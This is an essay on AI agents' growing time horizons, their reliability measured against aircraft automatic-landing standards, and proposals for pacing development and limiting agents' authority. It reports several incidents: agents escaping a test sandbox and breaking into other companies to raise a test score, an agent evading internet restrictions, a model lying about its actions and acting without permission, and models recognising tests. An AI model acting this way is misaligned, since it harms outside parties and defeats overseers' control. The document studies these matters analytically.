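An agent has a one-half chance of completing a task as long as its time horizon, and the slope determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Task length is the time a person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, notes that agents usually finish several times faster.

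The first four rows below come from a table that METR (2026) published in January.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
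| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The time horizon grew about 200-fold in the three years between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. The Trident took about as long to get from Category IIIA to Category IIIB.

In the January table, the time horizon doubled every 89 days when measured from 2024, every 131 days from 2023, and every 196 days from 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are about four months, including the one in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

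The recent values are also uncertain. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* how wide the interval for Opus 4.6 is. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

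The estimates also depend on the analysis. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It also found that leaving out the tasks anyone can read online lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic said it hadn't trained its model on those tasks, and METR suspected that the drop came from a few tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well.

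A straight line on METR's chart doesn't necessarily mean steady progress either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute tasks were nearly as hard for them as 30-minute tasks. A model therefore needed much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

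Horizons also vary with the kind of work. In a January 2026 note, METR reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require the model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

### One failure in two and one in ten million

A 50% success rate is useful if someone can check the result and try again, but it falls far short of the Air Registration Board's target of one fatal accident in ten million landings.

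METR also reports horizons for 80% success. Opus 4.6's was only a little over an hour, compared with 12 hours at 50%, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve gives these chances of failure:

| Time a person would need | Chance that Opus 4.6 fails |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 in 2 |
| 1 hour | about 1 in 5 |
| 1 minute | about 1 in 50 |
| 1 second | about 1 in 600 |

Even on one-second tasks, the predicted failure rate is more than 10,000 times the landing target. The lower rows are rough because occasional failures on easy tasks strongly affect the slope. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled and the 50% horizon fell to nine hours.

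The comparison is also harsh, since the Board counted fatal accidents and METR counts any failed task. People don't meet that standard either, as METR cites research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts. Pilots land far more safely than that because they usually have time to notice and correct a mistake.

METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If a model passed all six attempts at each of 228 tasks, about 1,400 in total, the formula used for the Trident's landings would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 450.

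Aircraft designers built a reliable landing system from unreliable channels by using several at once. This works less well with copies of the same AI model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, it would fail all six on only 1 task in 64. Most of its failures were therefore common-cause failures, and a vote among three copies would usually not have corrected them.

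METR's tasks are forgiving in other ways. Witkin objected in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores them all and that few penalize mistakes. An agent can often run a program, see it crash and fix it, but an autopilot gets one attempt at each flare.

### How long a model stays ahead

Another way to measure pace is to count how often the best model changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

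Many of these changes were small. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. At that pace, it rises about 2 points in seven weeks. But Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score spans nearly 7 points, so some new leaders may have been no better than the models they replaced.

Companies also don't have to switch each time a new model becomes the best, but those that do have only weeks to gather experience with each one. A widely used model can complete more tasks in a day than the Tridents made automatic landings in 15 years, so its common faults show up quickly, but its successor may have different ones.

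### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Developers now use AI to build AI, which could speed up progress. Anthropic has defined a threshold for this acceleration as two years' worth of progress in one year. In August 2026, it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point, and it invited METR to check.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its report on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding, that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores included those of unreleased models. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR estimated the overall speed-up at about double, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and attributed about 80% of the increase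 to AI. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one.

The METR report is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own statement, since outsiders did the work and had two more months of data. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Some of it may also come from catching up with competitors. Across the industry, Epoch's index seems to have grown fairly steadily since late 2024, at about 14 points a year. OpenAI used an internal version of the index and measured growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

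Estimates from inside the companies can also be too high. Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true of all the work that goes into a new model, progress would now be far more than twice as fast.

### Measuring authority separately

None of these figures measures authority, because two companies can give the same model very different permissions. One might let it only suggest changes to a program, while the other lets it make the changes and run the program.

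Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, showed that authority can be rated without testing capability. They read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a framework for AI agents, and scored what each agent could do, where it could do it, and how much a person oversaw it. Eight of the ten could run their own code, which allows almost any action a computer can perform. Seven had access to both the internet and the computer they ran on, and seven included agents that never consulted the user. The sample was small, and the three raters often disagreed about which actions an application allowed. The scores reflect what developers permitted, not necessarily how people used the applications.

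Most of the evidence on how AI is actually used comes from AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of stretches of work without a person stepping in grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They had moved from checking every action to watching and stepping in, much as pilots do with an autopilot.

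The length of these stretches grew smoothly even when Anthropic released new models, so users' growing trust probably explains part of the increase. The 45 minutes is how long the agent worked, while Opus 4.5's time horizon of more than five hours is based on how long tasks take a person. An agent may do several hours of human work in 45 minutes, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that people were giving Claude much less authority than it could handle.

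Companies also publish the share of their code that AI writes. Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share is a poor measure of AI's authority, since a person may have specified the change, reviewed it and decided to merge it.

The amount of work delegated to AI can grow quickly. At OpenAI, agents' daily working time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's November update. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

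A researcher who spent eight hours checking 5.7 agent-days of work would have about 10 minutes for each hour of an agent's work. That may be enough when the agent is monitoring a training run, which agents did successfully 79% of the time. It is less likely to be enough when the agent is writing the code that runs finished models, where agents succeeded only 25% of the time. Researchers still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, so the company had delegated much more of the execution than of the choice of what to try.

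These measures cover authority that people gave deliberately, but in several incidents in 2026 agents went beyond what anyone had authorized.

### Evidence of slower change

AI agents' results on real work are less impressive than their time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
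|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months. But in October agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while METR had estimated that a model released in February could complete half of the tasks that take people 12 hours.

The gap is wider at higher success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated that agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicted.

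Part of this gap exists because the skilled people METR hires to time its tasks don't know the project, so they take longer than someone who works on it every day. Naam wrote that this was thought to account for a factor of up to ten. The 16 minutes also include his own adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. OpenAI warned that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rate would understate the progress.

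Other tests on real or open-ended work gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's own index. For METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that capabilities on some tasks were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI tests, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

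Developers can train a model intensively on tasks that a computer can check, such as making a program pass its tests, but there is no similarly quick way to check whether a research direction was a good choice. The time horizon may therefore be growing fastest in work where people can most easily catch mistakes.

Outside the AI companies, adoption has been gradual. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026. A firm counts as using AI whether it lets an agent run its accounts or only drafts emails with a chatbot. The survey therefore doesn't measure authority directly, though firms that don't use AI have given it none.

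Many experts expect change to take decades. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026, the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The survey came before METR's report on Anthropic, and the institute thinks recent test results show that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

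## Whether AI can be given authority step by step

The organisations that use AI change much more slowly than the models do, and some researchers think this will give people enough time to learn.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time to learn

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building products from them and getting people to use the products. A laboratory can produce a better model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to change its procedures, train its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

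Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discussed another source of delay. A self-driving car or an agent that books travel has to fail in real conditions before its developers can fix what went wrong. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to suffer them. The VC10's engineers had the same problem, because they had to wait for more flights to learn whether a repair had worked.

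The blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in 2025 that many professionals were already using chatbots for consequential work. A doctor can type a patient's symptoms into a chatbot without telling anyone, whereas a regulator would notice if an airline started landing in fog.

Slow adoption also does not protect against failures inside the AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and the break-ins did not depend on any customer adopting AI.

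The practices of hospitals, banks and power companies will be better evidence than forecasts of how quickly AI gains authority. Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right that adoption is slow if these institutions still require a person to approve an agent's consequential actions years after agents become able to do the work. If they instead drop the approvals within weeks of each new release, there will be little time to learn from one step before taking the next.

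### Slowing capability on purpose

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted these tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the letter but expected the need for pacing to come "at some point in the future" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

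Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that point had arrived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that spending more on safety was no longer enough, and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and eventually internationally.

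Amodei doesn't want to stop AI development. He considers a stop infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Most of the letter's signatories also want AI to advance quickly by historical standards, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. They want to prevent a much faster acceleration, driven by AI that improves AI.

A slowdown needs a rule for when to wait. An earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, covered what developers should do together if one of them found dangerous capabilities in a model. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit that also depends on safety work, under which developers would agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence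 metric*.

Pachocki would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (average probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

The average here is a geometric mean. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one-eighth each time has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

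Perplexity would give regulators a single number, as runway visual range does for landing in fog. But companies can compare scores only if they use the same text and split it into tokens the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make an agent better at long tasks without improving its predictions. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed industry-wide limits on 30 November and wanted to use perplexity alongside other tests, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

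The case for pacing rests on the claim that safety work is falling behind. Developers could check this by training each new generation of models to misbehave in known ways and measuring how often their monitors detect it. If the monitors detect 95% of the misbehaviour through several generations developed at full speed, a slowdown is harder to justify. If the rate falls to 80% and then 60%, that would support Amodei's argument.

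### Whether more time would be enough

A different objection is that a general AI model lacks the fixed equations and narrow task that let regulators rely on calculation for automatic landing. On this view, speed is secondary, because a slower schedule wouldn't supply either one. Without them, the Trident's engineers would have had only their landing record, which was far too short to show that the system met the target.

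David Robinson comes close to this view. He helped draft OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches before he resigned. In October 2026 he wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" and that advanced AI needed safeguards more like those of aviation and nuclear power, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. He also thinks that OpenAI moves too fast and that researchers don't understand alignment (making AI act in accordance with human goals and values) well enough. Slowing down would fix the second problem only if researchers used the time to make progress.

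Companies can sometimes get around the problem by confining a general model to a narrow job. Suppose a company uses one to sort invoices, and the model can only choose one of twelve account codes. Although nobody can explain each choice, the company can list the twelve possible outcomes and work out which is worst. This limits the damage, as a weak servo does in an autopilot. This approach stops working once the model can write and run its own code, because there are then too many possible actions to list.

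Accurate predictions would be the best sign that more time was helping. If researchers could examine one new model after another and correctly predict roughly how often each would fail at a particular kind of work, they would have something like the fault analysis that regulators accepted for aircraft.

### Holding back authority while capability grows

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argued in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers choose how much an agent does without its user, and that this choice need not depend on the agent's capabilities. They defined five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

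They illustrated the levels with one agent that has the same model and tools at each level and gets the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At the first level, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report when asked. At the second, they divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At the third, the agent plans and does the research, and the user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over directly.

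Feng and colleagues also proposed autonomy certificates. An outside body would certify how an agent behaves, so that other developers and other agents would know what to expect. The body would need a way to measure autonomy, but ordinary tests measure only whether an agent finishes its task. It would also have to decide whether a certificate still applied after the developer changed the model.

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposed a system that would adjust an agent's authority as the evidence changes. The person or company responsible for the agent sets its maximum authority. Within that limit, the system allows only what current evidence supports, and that evidence must be valid and apply to present conditions.

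Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets and lets it trade on its own. If the market becomes volatile, those tests no longer apply, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system might then lower the agent's trading limit, require a person to approve each order, or let the agent only make recommendations. The system also assigns a new version number whenever the agent's authority changes. If the agent gets permission for an order under version 41 and the limits tighten before the order goes out, the system rejects the order because the current version is 42.

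Airlines already do something similar when an aircraft loses a landing channel at cruising height. The crew may have to use a higher minimum visibility for landing on that flight. Under Shajari's proposal, a new model wouldn't automatically inherit its predecessor's authority. But he tested the system only on simulated trading, and he warned that writing a social or ethical requirement into it guarantees nothing if nobody can observe whether the agent meets it.

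OpenAI has applied a version of this idea to its own models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), staff first train and test a model in isolation, then use it for their own work, and finally release it to customers, with a safety review before each move. OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring at first, and more on the model's own behaviour as its access grows.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It hopes these will eventually become safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be hard, because complex new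 behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A safety case for training has to cover a model that the training will change, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can argue about a finished design.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, a colleague who didn't write the safety case looks for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that the whole list would make a sufficient case for a very advanced model. He also wanted OpenAI to treat attempted misbehavior as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it.

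| Proposal | What it would require | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificates (Feng and colleagues) | An outside body that can measure how independently an agent acts | Whether a certificate predicts behaviour in real use |
| Authority that follows evidence (Shajari) | A record of which evidence supports each permission, and a gate the agent can't bypass | Everything beyond simulated trading |
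| Safety cases for training (OpenAI) | An argument about what a model may become during training, and people willing to reject it | Whether such arguments predict what training produces |

All three proposals assume that an AI can't get around its limits. An autopilot can't strengthen its own servo, but OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July. An agent that does this takes authority that nobody gave it, so its authority is no longer separate from its capability.

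The response may also be too slow. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff then had 30 minutes to check for a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. An agent that works several times faster than a person could do several hours of a person's work in that hour.

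OpenAI now has its strongest models try to break out of its isolated systems. If outside testers confirm that each new generation of models still fails to get out, giving AI authority step by step will look practical even as its capability grows. Another escape from the strengthened systems would suggest that companies have to limit capability as well as authority.

### What 30,000 tasks would show

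Before giving an agent more authority, a company might want to show that the agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. By the formula used for the Trident, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent tasks without a serious mistake. The Tridents took about nine years to make that many automatic landings. A thousand copies of an agent, each finishing a task every 20 minutes, would need 10 hours to do that many tasks. Ten thousand copies could do 30 million tasks in six weeks, enough to test for a rate of one in ten million.

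Developers have other advantages over airlines. They can repeat the same emergency thousands of times without endangering anyone, and they can rerun every test on each new model.

But someone has to check the results. At 10 minutes a task, 30,000 tasks would take one person 5,000 hours. Another AI model could check them faster, but if it detects only half of the serious mistakes, the company needs twice as many tasks. A copy of the agent's model might miss exactly the mistakes that the agent makes.

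The tasks also have to be independent, which near copies are not. Suppose the 30,000 tasks consist of 300 kinds with 100 variations of each, and the model either handles every variation of a kind or fails them all. The company would then learn only as much as it would from 300 tasks.

The table shows how much 30,000 clean results would prove if one of these problems affected them.

| Problem with the test | Tasks that count | Highest plausible rate of serious mistakes |
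|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The checker misses half of the mistakes | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The model recognizes nine tests in ten and makes no mistakes in those | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Only 300 kinds of task | 300 | 1 in 100 |

The mix of tasks in real work may also differ from the mix in the test. If 1% of the test tasks were unusual, the company tried only 300 unusual tasks, so the agent could still fail at 1 in 100 of that kind. If unusual tasks make up a fifth of its real work, those failures alone could amount to 1 task in 500.

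An AI model may recognize that it is being tested, a problem aircraft engineers never had. A Trident's servos worked the same way whether or not an inspector was on board. A model that has learned to behave well in tests may behave differently in use, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal this. OpenAI's guidelines therefore require its staff to track whether models recognize tests and change their behaviour.

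Evidence that an AI system is reliable becomes weaker when the system is updated. Suppose engineers think there is a 1 in 20 chance that an update has introduced a fault that appears once in 100 tasks. Even if the old version was perfect, they should expect the new one to fail an average of once in 2,000 tasks, five times the limit of 1 in 10,000. Testing the new version on about 300 tasks would give a 95% chance of revealing such a fault, but a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks would again require about 30,000.

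GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026, did worse on alignment tests than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It was more often dishonest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Good results from the earlier model would have been misleading evidence of how the later one would behave.

Fleets of agents can repeat a test overnight, but they can't quickly replace what people learn by using a model. If users need three months to discover a fault, it may surface only after the company has replaced the model. Companies could show how well evidence about one model applies to the next by publishing a predicted rate of serious mistakes before each release, then comparing it with what users report. Close agreement across several versions would justify letting a new model keep some of the previous one's authority, while repeated surprises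 would mean that each new model has to start again.

### Who can refuse the next step

The Trident's makers needed the Air Registration Board's approval for their automatic landing system, and no rival manufacturer could offer British airlines an unapproved one instead. AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much authority to give their systems.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto a training run. But all three work for the company, and its executives have put the schedule first in the past. Months before the July attack, two employees warned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to release the models on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried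 by DT Next. OpenAI said it took security concerns seriously but recognized "a need to move faster".

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking up. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. An outside evaluator's career wouldn't depend on the company in the same way, but OpenAI was still finalizing its contracts with outside assessors at the time.

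Competition makes refusal even harder. Axios described the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slow down. OpenAI said its own September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and gave this as a reason for shared limits.

Even so, companies did hold back several times in 2026.

| Month | What the company held back | Reason |
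|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run | The July attack, and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking |
| September | OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models | An agent got past internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot |
| September | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission |
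| November | Anthropic's first stage of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | More time for security and alignment, with no particular incident |

OpenAI said its stricter security had caused significant expense and delay, and its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

But OpenAI's pauses followed failures, so they don't show that it would stop in time to prevent one. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier than shelving a better model would have been. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

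Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because no incident forced it. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 27% in six weeks. But if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated, the company would have to pause progress for six months of every year to return to its earlier pace.

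Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors viewed the decision, especially less than two weeks after the company went public.

Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to go faster by racing them. In September he had suggested that Anthropic quietly hold back its next large models while OpenAI was being cautious. He didn't ask for a public commitment, because of legal concerns about companies coordinating their releases.

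A law could remove both the competitive disadvantage and the legal doubt. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that legislation require tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

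Governments have been less willing to slow AI development. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and China's Global Times called Amodei's first essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Florida's attorney general, however, asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until outsiders had approved its safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Aviation has industry standards bodies too, but a regulator decides whether an aircraft may fly.

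Amodei said Anthropic would extend its delay if he wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If a rival released a stronger model and Anthropic still waited, that would be better evidence of restraint than anything in 2026. Stronger evidence still would be a developer withholding a profitable model it wanted to release, because an outside evaluator had rejected it, while competitors sold theirs.
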